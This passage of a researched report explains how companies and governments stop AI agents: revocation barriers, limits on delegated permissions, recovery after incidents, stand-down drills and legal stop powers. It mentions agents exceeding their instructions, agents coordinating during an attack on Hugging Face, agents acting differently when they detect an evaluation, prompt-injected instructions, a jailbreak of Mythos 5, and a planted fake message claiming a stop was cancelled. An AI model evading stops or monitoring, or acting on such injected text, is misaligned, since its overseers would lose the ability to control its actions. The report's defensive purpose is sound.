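4. Account for every message between services. Each one must end up accepted into a job on the record, refused at a barrier or expired.
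5. Collect a signed report from each service and return one of three verdicts: stopped, not stopped or cannot tell.

There is a delay between the first and third steps. Suppose the company makes its ledger entry at noon and the bank's barrier goes up 35 seconds later. A payment the bank accepts 20 seconds after noon stands, and the bank must issue a receipt showing that the payment came before the barrier. The bank refuses a payment that arrives a minute after noon. The bank compares each payment only with its own barrier, so the protocol works even if the bank's clock and the company's disagree.

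A verdict of "stopped" therefore means that every payment accepted before the barrier is on a list and that no more can be accepted after it. Bad payments may still have gone through before the barrier, and the list would save the finance clerks from having to work out which ones to chase.

If the bank checks authority at the commit point, just before the money moves, the barrier also stops payments waiting in the bank's queue. If the bank checks only when it receives an instruction, queued payments count as already accepted, and the company has to cancel them separately.

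The fourth step is needed because every service can correctly report that it has no work while work still exists. Suppose the agent program sends an invoice to the document checker and then reports that it has nothing left. If the checker reports an empty queue just before the invoice arrives, anyone who combines the two reports would wrongly conclude that the work had ended.

Computer scientists have studied this problem, called distributed termination detection, for decades. In a method that Edsger Dijkstra and Carel Scholten published in 1980, programs acknowledge the messages they receive. Each program waits to acknowledge the message that first gave it work until it is idle and all the messages it sent have been acknowledged. The whole job is over when the program that started it has received all its acknowledgements. Friedemann Mattern later developed methods based on counting messages.

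Zhu and Wang track each message's identity as well as the number of messages, because a lost message and a duplicate could cancel out in the count. They also need to check more than whether programs are busy, because the document checker can be working on audit's jobs after purchasing's authority has ended, and a scheduled payment can be waiting at the bank while every program is idle.

The verdict is "not stopped" if any job is known to be running under the old authority, even if other services haven't responded. If no such job is known but some evidence is missing, the verdict is "cannot tell". A missing response never counts as "stopped", however long the wait. Zhu and Wang justify this with the case of a service that can neither list its pending work nor block it. The evidence would look the same whether the service held a delayed payment or nothing, so any method that declared it stopped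 would be wrong if it held the payment.

For the document checker's 12 jobs, the protocol gives a more precise result than deleting the checker or leaving it alone. The seven purchasing jobs must end, and audit's four continue unchanged. For the remaining job, the protocol's decision depends on the authority the checker was actually using, which was purchasing's, even though audit could have authorized the work. The job may continue only if the system makes a fresh decision under audit's current permission and switches the job over in a single step, without changing the job or widening its effects. If the job had needed approval from both departments, it would have to end.

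Zhu and Wang tested the protocol on 17 cases, and all 17 produced the expected outcome. In the central comparison, a program scheduled an action, acknowledged a cancellation and then tried to carry out the action anyway. With only a cancellation, the action went through in both cases. It also went through when the company had retired the authority in its ledger but the service had no barrier. With a barrier, the service refused the action in both cases. It also refused after a restart and when the request came from a program with an out-of-date copy of the ledger. This is good evidence that the barrier, not the cancellation, stops late actions.

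A separately written checker agreed on all 17 cases. It also rejected all 44 records that the researchers had altered to hide or misstate something, even though they had recalculated the checksums to make the records look intact. An operator would therefore need to do more than edit the log to hide a late payment.

The test suite is small, and Zhu and Wang wrote both the cases and the expected answers. Everything ran on local files, with no bank, mail service or outside agent involved, and the "payments" were entries in a log. The guarantee covers only services that the company has registered, and only if every action on them passes through a barrier. It would not cover an agent that employees installed without telling anyone.

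The purchasing company would also need the bank and the checker's operator to adopt the protocol. Until they do, it can follow the same steps by telephone. It would note when it withdrew the authority, ask each firm when that firm began refusing the agent's requests, and compare its log of what the agent sent with each firm's log of what arrived. If a firm can't answer, the company should record "cannot tell" and keep watching the account.

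### Limiting a chain of agents in advance

The company will have less to account for if each sub-agent can do less in the first place. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, describes a system that narrows permissions every time one agent delegates to another. It describes an agent's scope by four sets: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may see (D), and the combinations of actions it may not perform (X). When an agent with scope S₁ delegates to one whose role allows S₂, the new scope is:

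S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

A sub-agent can do only what both its own role and its parent agent's scope allow, and it is subject to every prohibition from either. For example, if a purchasing agent may read invoices and make payments but its checker sub-agent's role allows only reading, the checker can't make payments. If the company forbids the purchasing agent from emailing outsiders after reading a confidential contract, the checker inherits that prohibition.

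Budgets shrink in the same way. If a task allows 20 irreversible actions and the purchasing agent has used 14, the checker starts with those 14 already used and can take at most six. Without this rule, an agent could get around its limit by creating sub-agents with fresh budgets. Muruaga proves that the harm an agent can cause never grows from one step of the chain to the next, as long as each agent inherits what its parent has used.

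To test the system, Muruaga assumed that an attacker had already fooled the model, and inserted the harmful action directly after the agent's first legitimate one. On AgentDojo, a standard set of attacks on agents, the success rate of data theft fell from between 75 and 100 percent to zero in all four areas tested. The success rate of attempts to manipulate data or actions fell from 90.5 to 12.1 percent, but only when the system also compared each action with the declared task. The share of ordinary tasks that agents completed also fell, by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

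The guarantee against forbidden combinations holds only if the company has listed all of them and the system handles requests one at a time. Other designs also narrow permissions at each step, but *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) cautions that this is an intuition shared by a few early sources, not a consensus.

For the purchasing agent, the main weakness is that Muruaga's system doesn't check the details of each request. The agent is allowed to make payments, and a $2,500 payment to a thief's account is the same type of action as one to a supplier. Narrower permissions would keep the document checker from paying anyone, but the company would still need the bank or a clerk to check the account number.

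## Recovering from a stop and rehearsing it

Suppose the company discovers at noon that the purchasing agent has been misbehaving since eleven, and cuts off all its access. The bank, the mail service and the supplier database now reject the agent's requests. But some supplier records are wrong, invoices keep arriving in the mailbox, and the company doesn't yet know which payments went out.

Developers explain recovery less clearly than what their agents can do. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) examined 63 public sources on AI agents, including research papers, and found that only two clearly described how to recover from an agent's actions or roll them back, while another 38 did so partially. Companies may have recovery plans they haven't published, so these figures don't show how common such plans are.

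### The American guide of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, the US technical standards agency NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA published ten practices for handling agents that exceed their instructions. The document's title refers to "super intelligence" (SI) because an executive order requires American agencies to use that term for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* sets out the practices in their five stages.

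| Stage | Practices | Some of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Build technical controls. 2. Get the organization and its staff ready. | Limit agents' access, hold drills, assess the risk before each run or group of runs |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity. 4. Test and protect the monitors. | Plant decoys that reveal an agent outside its limits |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence. 6. Shut down undesired activity. | Pause similar agents, revoke credentials, remove hidden ways back in |
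| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before restarting. | Rebuild from trusted copies, test every control |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties. 9. Notify the government. 10. Share information publicly. | Tell organizations whose systems the agent entered, even if they weren't its target |

The guide is voluntary and mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to companies that only use such agents. CISA singled out unreleased agents with reduced safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the guide to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, though the agencies say it isn't legal guidance.

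The agencies define an "SI control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's limits or oversight. Their examples include unauthorized financial transactions. An action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker directed it. The purchasing agent could therefore cause a control incident by changing a supplier's account number on its own initiative, but not by making the same change because of an instruction hidden in an invoice, although the company would have the same money to recover in both cases.

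An executive at the security company Mitiga criticizes this definition in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* The executive counts roughly 30 reports of unauthorized agent actions that four AI companies disclosed between July and October. About half of these incidents reached an outside party, and none of the victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time. The guide also tells an AI company to revoke the credentials it controls, which leaves victims to revoke the agent's access to their systems. Mitiga has a commercial interest in worrying potential victims, but the guide does have this gap. The purchasing company can use the advice on evidence and restarting, but it will have to make its own arrangements with the bank.

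### Keep the evidence before repairing anything

The agencies advise keeping whatever investigators need, including the model's weights and any tool calls the system rejected. The purchasing company doesn't have the weights, but it can record which version of the model it was using. It should also keep the agent's instructions, its tool calls and the model's outputs. Rejected calls are worth keeping even though they changed nothing, because an investigator would learn a good deal from, for example, five refused payments to the same unknown account.

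The company can't count on reproducing the incident later. Participants at a NIST workshop in May noted that AI systems may produce different outputs under similar conditions, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

The company should cut the agent's connections before copying anything, because copying a server's memory can take several minutes and the harm in this illustration is about $1,700 a minute. It should leave the server running until the copy is complete, because switching it off erases its memory and, on some cloud services, deletes the disk as well.

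Cleaning up can also destroy evidence. If an employee finds a false note in the agent's memory and immediately deletes it, it may be impossible to work out which payments the note affected. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, recommends quarantining such material and recording what the agent derived from it before deleting anything.

Companies often delete their logs too soon. A TechRadar contributor gives 90 days as a typical retention period. OpenAI told Australia about a breach after 84 days, which would have left a victim that kept logs for 90 days only six days to save them. Google took about four months to confirm a breach that affected three companies, and by then the earliest entries would have been gone for about a month.

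Good records also let a company check old work when somebody discovers a new fault. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* reports that Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. Two of the organizations Anthropic contacted hadn't noticed. The commentary proposes recording each run's software version and settings, who approved it and what changed. With such records, the purchasing company could tell months later whether a newly discovered bug had affected its payments.

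A copy of the mailbox contains personal information that the company may have promised to delete, so keeping everything could break that promise. National Law Review advises companies to settle such conflicts before an incident.

### Sort out what the agent did

Next, the company compares the agent program's log with the bank's. If they disagree, the bank's log is better evidence of what the bank received, because the agent program couldn't write to it. Suppose the comparison gives these results for the hour before noon (the counts are invented, and each payment is the usual $2,500).

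| State at noon | Payments | Value | What the company should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not sent | 3 | $7,500 | Discard the requests and give the invoices to a clerk |
| Pending at the bank | 4 | $10,000 | Have the bank hold them, then cancel or release each one |
| Completed | 31 | $77,500 | Check each against its invoice and try to recover the bad ones |
| Uncertain | 1 | $2,500 | Ask the bank, and don't send it again yet |

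The company should immediately ask the bank to hold all four pending payments, before sorting any of them, because releasing a good payment an hour late is much easier than recovering a bad one. If the payments go out at the rate the agent submitted them, one every 100 seconds, by 12:05 p.m. the bank will be able to stop only one of the four.

If the company can't reverse a completed action, it can compensate by taking a new action that offsets it. For example, it can send a supplier a second email that corrects a false statement in the first.

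Computer scientists have a standard method for this. In 1987, Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing a long job, which they called a saga, into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ and giving each a compensating step, C₁, C₂ and so on. If the job fails after step j, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse:

T₁, T₂, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₂, C₁

Suppose the agent changed a supplier's account number, paid the invoice, marked it as paid and emailed a confirmation. The company would work in reverse order, sending a correction, marking the invoice as unpaid, asking for the money back and then restoring the account number. Restoring the number first might erase the wrong one, which the company needs to trace the payment. Until the number is restored, someone should flag the record so that no clerk pays from it.

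The method works only if every compensating step succeeds, and a thief is unlikely to return stolen money. The company may then have to record a loss and make an insurance claim.

It also shouldn't restore the whole supplier database from the eleven o'clock copy. That would undo the agent's changes, but also any corrections employees made during the same hour.

### Paying an invoice only once

The uncertain payment is the easiest to make worse. The agent program lost its connection before the bank replied, so sending the instruction again could pay the supplier twice.

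Suppose a late payment costs $50 and the company couldn't recover a duplicate payment of $2,500. Let q be the probability that the bank received the instruction. The expected loss is $2,500 × q from resending it and $50 × (1 − q) from waiting. These are equal when q is about 2 percent, so the company should resend only if it is almost certain that the bank received nothing, and usually it should ask the bank first.

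A unique transaction identifier, called an idempotency key, makes it safe to repeat an instruction. The agent program assigns one to each intended payment, saves it and sends it with the instruction. The bank stores the identifier with the result. If the same identifier arrives again, the bank returns the stored result without moving more money. Zhu and Wang's *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* proposes a protocol that treats a repeated request with the same identifier but different contents as a conflict. A bank with this rule would refuse a second instruction that used the old identifier with a new account number.

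The program has to use the same identifier whenever it retries an invoice payment. If it generates a new one, the bank treats the retry as a second payment. This can easily happen after a restart if the program saved its progress but not the identifier. The program could build the identifier from the supplier's number and the invoice number, adding the instalment number if the supplier accepts part payments.

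Even a well-chosen identifier won't prevent every duplicate payment. Some payment services discard identifiers after about a day, so a payment that the agent repeats three days later could go through again. A clerk who pays through the bank's website may not use an identifier. Before anyone pays by hand, the company should therefore list every invoice the agent handled and mark each as paid, unpaid or unknown.

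### Keeping the work going without the agent

An agent's absence can cause harm, so stopping it doesn't by itself put the company in a safe state. For purchasing, a safe state means the agent can't act, clerks aren't relying on altered records and suppliers who can't wait are getting paid. In advising infrastructure operators on cyberattacks, CISA officials speak of preserving a "minimum viable set of operations" during an incident, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. The idea also applies to stopping an agent.

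One clerk can handle 12 invoices an hour, compared with the agent's 36, so the backlog would grow by 24 an hour, or 192 over an eight-hour day. If no more than a third of the invoices are urgent, one clerk can pay those and leave the rest. Otherwise the company needs more clerks, or a simple conventional program that pays only regular bills, such as rent, whose amount and account number haven't changed.

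Switching the agent to another provider's model makes sense only if the original model has become unavailable or the company knows that the model was at fault. If the cause was a bad instruction or a malicious invoice, a different model might make the same payments. Unavailability is a realistic worry. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, an executive at the security company Illumio warns that losing a model could disrupt workflows overnight. Another security executive expects smaller companies to suffer most, because they are likely to depend on the same few models.

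### Conditions for switching the agent back on

Before restarting the agent, the company has to establish that nothing from the old run can continue. Zhu and Wang's verdict of "stopped" covers the old authority, but it doesn't mean that anyone has corrected the agent's earlier actions or finished its work.

Moon Lee's *From Revocation to Closure* (2026) addresses a similar problem for agents that a company is retiring. As Zhu and Wang summarize it, Lee's system checks four kinds of evidence against requirements written beforehand. The table gives a plausible version of this check for the purchasing agent.

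| Evidence about | Question for the purchasing company |
|---|---|
| Authority | Does any service still accept the agent's credentials? |
| Execution | Is any program or sub-agent still working for it? |
| Commitment | Will the bank or a supplier still act on something it arranged? |
| Operational state | Are its memories or changed settings still in use? |

Lee's checks can't stop anything themselves. They would also presumably miss a service that the company had left out of its requirements.

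The company also has to find the cause. The American agencies advise replaying the incident or otherwise testing that the strengthened controls would have caught it. For the purchasing agent, that means running the recorded payment requests from before noon through the new checks, with no connection to the bank, to see which ones the checks block. Giving the model the same invoices again is a weaker test because the model may behave differently. If nobody can find the cause, the agent could go back to drafting payments for clerks, but it shouldn't submit any itself.

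Restoring a clean copy of the agent program isn't enough if the agent keeps its old memory. For example, the memory might contain a false note that a supplier has moved to a new bank and that a manager has confirmed the account number. The repaired agent could then pay the same thief after the restart. Lu would require a check of the configuration and a review of any saved state before a restart. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* extends the review to summaries, search indexes, cached plans, learned skills and files shared with other agents. According to the survey, existing research supports this broader list but doesn't prove it necessary.

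The company should grant the agent's permissions from scratch instead of turning the old ones back on. Someone has to justify each permission, and the agent gets a new credential for it. The company drops any that nobody can justify, which might include permission to change suppliers' account numbers if clerks can make those changes themselves. TechRadar's contributor also recommends searching for anything the agent left behind, such as newly authorized applications or notes to other agents, because these could let it get around its new limits.

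A limited trial comes next. The purchasing agent could start with read-only access, then draft payments for a clerk to approve, and later submit a few payments an hour by itself. Anthropic also restored access to its Fable 5 model in stages after the government order in June.

The company can calculate how long the approval stage should last. If the agent's true error rate is r, its chance of getting n payments right in a row is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when r is about 3/n. Paying by hand costs the company $800 an hour. At full speed the agent moves $90,000 an hour, so it becomes more expensive than the clerks if it misdirects more than about 0.9 percent of its payments. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is lower, the company needs about 340 correct payments in a row, which one clerk can check in 28 hours. This assumes that the trial invoices resemble the ones that caused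 the trouble, so the company should include some from the same suppliers.

Finally, a named person has to approve the restart. The agencies recommend documenting the decision and the remaining risk, and resuming only when senior leadership is satisfied. The finance director would be a better choice than the manager of the team that runs the agent, because that manager will be hearing complaints about the backlog. The written approval should state what would stop the agent again, for example a single payment to an account that no clerk has verified.

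### A stand-down drill

A company that first tries these steps during an emergency will probably find that a phone number is out of date or a clerk can't log in. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls for a stand-down drill, in which an organization tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have no access and have stopped acting. It also calls for testing the agents as a team. The agents that attacked Hugging Face found a way to communicate, and testing each one alone could have missed what they did together.

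In *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, Tsipursky describes a stop rehearsal for network operators. An employee gives a test agent several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and a pending message to a contractor, then withdraws its permission halfway through. Someone independently checks that the queued work has stopped and that the logs recorded what happened. Tsipursky also recommends hiding a malicious instruction in a document the agent has to summarize.

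For the purchasing company, a drill could go as follows:

1. Connect test copies of the purchasing agent and the document checker to a practice bank account, with invented invoices.
2. Give them enough work to leave one payment queued, another scheduled for the next day, a document half checked and a message waiting in the shared mailbox.
3. Have the employee on call order the stop partway through, on a day nobody has announced.
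4. Have testers from outside the team try the old credentials and read each service's own log. They should keep watching until after the scheduled payment was due.
5. Hand the work to clerks, then bring the agents back in stages.

The testers could add a message to the mailbox claiming that a manager has cancelled the stop. Even if the agent believes the message, it should be unable to pay anyone.

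### What to measure

| Measure | How to take it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the first bad action to the first alert | The testers chose an obvious fault |
| Time to decide | From the alert to the stop order | Staff were expecting a drill |
| Time to take effect | From the order to the last service's refusal | An average hides one slow service |
| Share of services covered | Services that refused, divided by all those the agent could reach | It leaves out services that nobody listed |
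| Actions completed after the order | A count from the services' own logs | The testers stopped counting too early |
| Unrelated work interrupted | Other agents' or departments' jobs that failed | A test system has little other work to interrupt |
| Time to restore | From the order to normal service | A hasty restart improves the figure |

The share of services covered can overstate how much harm a stop prevents. Suppose the mailbox and the supplier database refuse the agent's requests but the bank still accepts them. The stop has reached two of the three services, or 67 percent, but 90 percent of the illustrative hourly harm continues. Weighting each service by the harm it can cause gives a coverage of 10 percent.

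How fast a stop needs to be depends on the work. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, which concerns military systems, proposes that people must be able to contain an AI system's unauthorized actions within the time the mission requires. If the bank takes seven minutes to send a payment, a hold that arrives six minutes after the stop order can still catch payments submitted in the last minute before the order, but a hold that arrives after eight minutes is too late for any payment submitted before it.

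No organization appears to have published the results of a stand-down drill with several agents. The closest public figure comes from a real incident. Eurasia Review reports that the UK's AI Security Institute noticed unusual data transfers during a test on 28 July, and had ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. That hour covers deciding to stop and carrying out the stop, but not the time before anyone noticed or the time to restore service.

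An earlier CISA exercise brought together more than 50 AI experts, but SecurityWeek describes its aims as improving response plans and information sharing, not testing whether agents would stop. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST is considering discussion exercises of its own. Until companies publish results, a buyer told that a vendor's agents stop in ten seconds has little to compare that figure with.

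### What a passed drill leaves open

Lu points out that a successful check confirms only the conditions it tested, and that changing the relevant configuration requires a new check. If the purchasing company passes a drill in March and connects the agent to a second bank in April, the March result doesn't cover the second bank. A drill on a weekday morning doesn't show whether anyone answers the bank's telephone on a Sunday night, or whether the stop works while the authorization service is down.

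Small tests can also miss problems. Matthew Rogers of CISA, speaking about recovery in general, told infrastructure operators that short, isolated tests may make it seem that everything works, but "until you test it for real on your whole system, you just don't know". The purchasing company can't safely test everything for real, because that would interrupt actual payments. It could start with a practice account and later stop the live agent for an hour at a quiet time, with clerks ready to take over.

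Agents may also behave differently in a drill. Lu warns that a capable agent may detect an evaluation and change its behaviour. An agent that stops in a drill might look for a way around the stop when it has a real deadline. This is a good reason to judge a drill by what the bank refuses rather than by whether the agent cooperates.

A few successful drills don't prove much either. By the same arithmetic as for the payment trial, ten passed drills in a row are consistent with a stop that fails about a quarter of the time. A company that drills every three months would need two and a half years to run ten drills, and it would probably have changed the agent several times by then. It can learn faster by testing parts of the stop more often. For example, it could revoke a test token at the bank every night and have a program check that the bank refuses it.

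## When governments can order an AI system stopped

A company can lose its agent overnight if a government acts against the model behind it, however well the company has rehearsed its own stop procedure. This happened in June 2026 to every customer using Anthropic's two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. American officials had no general power to halt an AI system, so they used export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreign users.

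### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. According to Perez, it was the same model as Mythos 5, but with classifiers that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use Mythos 5, which lacked some of the safeguards.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday, the company received an order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order included its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone the same day. The order came in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that required a licence for any foreign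 access and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

One of the government's reasons was a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to a Reuters report in the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). An administration official gave a more immediate cause in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying another company had claimed it could "jailbreak" Mythos, meaning get around its safeguards. The government seems to have named a danger in its letter without giving evidence. Anthropic complained that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern.

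Anthropic had seen a demonstration of what it believed to be the jailbreak, which was essentially a request for the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The model found a few minor, known vulnerabilities. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find such flaws without any bypass, and nobody had shown Anthropic a jailbreak that led to harm. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, and the government published nothing that would let outsiders check the company's account.

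The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis, because it lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law didn't require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

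On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for selected organizations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Perez writes that Anthropic had first trained a classifier that blocked the demonstrated bypass. DW reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. OpenAI complied under protest, although its arrangement with the government was voluntary.

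### An order narrower than the switch

The government ordered a suspension only for foreign nationals, but it applied to everyone because Anthropic had no way to restrict access by nationality. In practice, a company can carry out a narrow order only if its systems already make the distinctions the order requires.

Agents make this distinction harder. Suppose the purchasing company is American and one of its finance clerks is Canadian. The provider sees requests arriving under the company's key and can't tell who will read the answers. It could ask every business customer to vouch for its staff, but that would take weeks. Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable 5 down.

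Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. To run such checks, a provider with hundreds of millions of users would have to collect and protect nationality records for all of them, in case of an order that might never come. Blocking connections from abroad would take much less work, but it wouldn't have satisfied the order in this case, which also covered foreigners living in the United States.

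If the purchasing agent had run on Fable 5, it would have lost its model for 12 weekdays. That would have cost $288,000, assuming eight-hour days and the illustrative cost of $3,000 an hour for a suspended agent. The company could have avoided most of that cost by switching to another of Anthropic's models, which the order didn't cover, but it would have needed to test the second model on its own invoices beforehand.

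The withdrawal stopped only new output from the two models, so agent programs could still carry out any requests they already held.

### What the laws in force allow

Several governments have written stopping rules specifically for AI. The table lists the main ones, based on the provisions Perez reproduces.

| Provision | Who can order or decide | Who must act | Trigger | Does it reach a running system? |
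|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14(4)(e) | The person the deployer assigns to oversee the system | The provider, who must build in the stop | That person's judgment | Yes, but no public authority can use it |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(5) | The deployer | The deployer | Reason to think that use according to the instructions may create a risk | Yes, but only the deployer's own use |
| EU AI Act, Article 79 | The national market surveillance authority | The operator | A finding that a system presents a risk and breaks the Act | Only through a recall |
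| EU AI Act, Article 93(1)(c) | The European Commission | The provider of a general-purpose model | The Commission considers it necessary | Only through withdrawal or recall of the model |
| Korea, Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, Article 60 | The head of any central government agency | The developer, provider or user | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies | Yes |
| Vietnam, Law on AI, Article 12 | The competent state agency | The developer and provider, who must also act unprompted | A serious incident | Yes |
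| China, generative AI measures (2023), Article 21 | The regulator | The provider | Refusal to correct a violation, or serious circumstances | It stops the service, not the system |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026), Articles 24 and 30 | The provider or the regulator | The provider | A major security threat, or refusal to correct a violation | It stops the service, not the system |

The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Article 14(4)(e) requires the provider to equip such a system with a "stop" button, or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The Act doesn't define a safe state. For an agent that works through other organizations' services, what counts as safe would depend on what those services were doing when somebody pressed the button.

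Article 26(5) requires the deployer to suspend its use of a high-risk system and inform the provider or distributor and the authority. However, the duty concerns risks that remain when the deployer follows the provider's instructions, and Perez objects that the Act gives the deployer no independent way to discover them. Also, when one deployer suspends its use, every other customer's copy keeps running.

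Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, a public authority that finds that a system presents a risk and doesn't comply with the Act must require the operator to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the operator fails to do so, the authority must take its own measures to restrict or recall the system. Article 82 covers systems that comply with the Act but still present a risk. Withdrawal mainly concerns what companies may sell, so these powers extend to a system already in use only because the Act defines a recall to include "taking out of service or disabling the use". Fifteen working days is also a long time for an agent. One that made 36 decisions an hour, eight hours a day, would make 4,320 before the deadline.

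Under Article 93(1)(c), the Commission may request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, the kind behind most agents. A provider that refuses the request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the Act's high-risk duties, including Articles 14 and 26, until December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Under the Act's own timetable, the authorities' powers in Articles 79 and 93 have applied since August 2026. Until the postponed duties take effect, a European authority may therefore be able to recall a system that the Act did not require to have a stop button. The purchasing agent would probably fall outside the high-risk rules even in 2028, because paying invoices isn't on the list of high-risk uses.

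Korea's law comes closest to an emergency stop. The head of any central government agency may ask a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown", and the recipient must comply unless they have good cause not to. But the minister responsible for technology can only recommend that companies prepare for one, so an agency might request a shutdown that the recipient has no way to carry out. Perez also doubts that the power would work in an emergency, because it is spread across so many agencies and has no dedicated institution behind it. Korea's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, also lets the government order violations stopped after an investigation, and it funds research into how to carry out the older law's emergency shutdown.

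According to Perez, Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, sets out who must stop an AI system more completely than any other country's. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system without waiting for an order, and the state agency can also require a suspension. During a transition period of 12 to 18 months, the authorities can also suspend older systems they judge likely to cause serious harm, even before an incident.

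China's provisions mainly serve to control information. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, and regulators can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make corrections. The 2026 measures, which cover services that imitate human companions, also require providers to limit or stop a service that faces a major security threat and to keep the records. The maximum fine under those measures is 200,000 yuan, which is very little for a big technology company.

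### Seven of forty

Perez surveyed forty instruments for governing AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to make stopping possible: the EU's AI Act, two Korean laws, two sets of Chinese measures, Vietnam's law and a Californian law on labelling AI-generated content.

Three of the seven instruments target systems in operation: the EU's Act, the older Korean law and Vietnam's law. The EU's Act leaves the stop to private companies, so Korea and Vietnam are the only places in the survey where an official can directly order a running system to halt. No instrument in force covers the servers an agent runs on, the chips that run the model or the power supply, which are three of the six places where Perez finds an agent can be stopped.

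The count of forty makes such rules look a little rarer than they are, because it includes 13 American state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop. Treating those 13 as one entry would make the share seven of 28, or a quarter. The survey also leaves out general laws that can apply to AI, such as the export controls that led to the June withdrawal. A government without a specific power to stop AI systems may therefore still be able to stop a model under a general law, though probably with fewer safeguards than a dedicated law would contain.

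American laws on advanced AI mostly require reports. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring. If people are in imminent danger, the developer must tell an authority within 24 hours. Neither law gives anyone the power to stop the model after a report. A federal executive order of June 2026 sets up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to new models before their wider release, and explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

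The AI companies' own policies don't fill this gap. According to Perez, the policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI cover delaying development or withholding a release, but not halting a model that customers are already using.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the US Congress, would create the first American power to stop a running AI system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9917. The description of the bill here is based on the sponsors' draft of 13 July.

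The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at cloud prices. It applies to a company that operates such a system, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar channel, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Secretary of Homeland Security would update these definitions annually. Purely personal, academic and non-commercial use is exempt.

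Each covered company would have to be able to stop the model from producing output, terminate users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider a graded set of measures, from slowing the model or disabling one capability to moving dependent work onto a backup. The Secretary would also have to consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

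An emergency order requires a "covered incident", which means any of these events outside structured testing:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
- It conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
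- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, for example by changing safety restrictions without authorization.

The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and could then order action proportionate to the incident. The company must preserve the model's weights and operating data, notify affected users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. The Secretary must verify compliance and report to Congress. The company has 48 hours to ask for reconsideration, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the request fails. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

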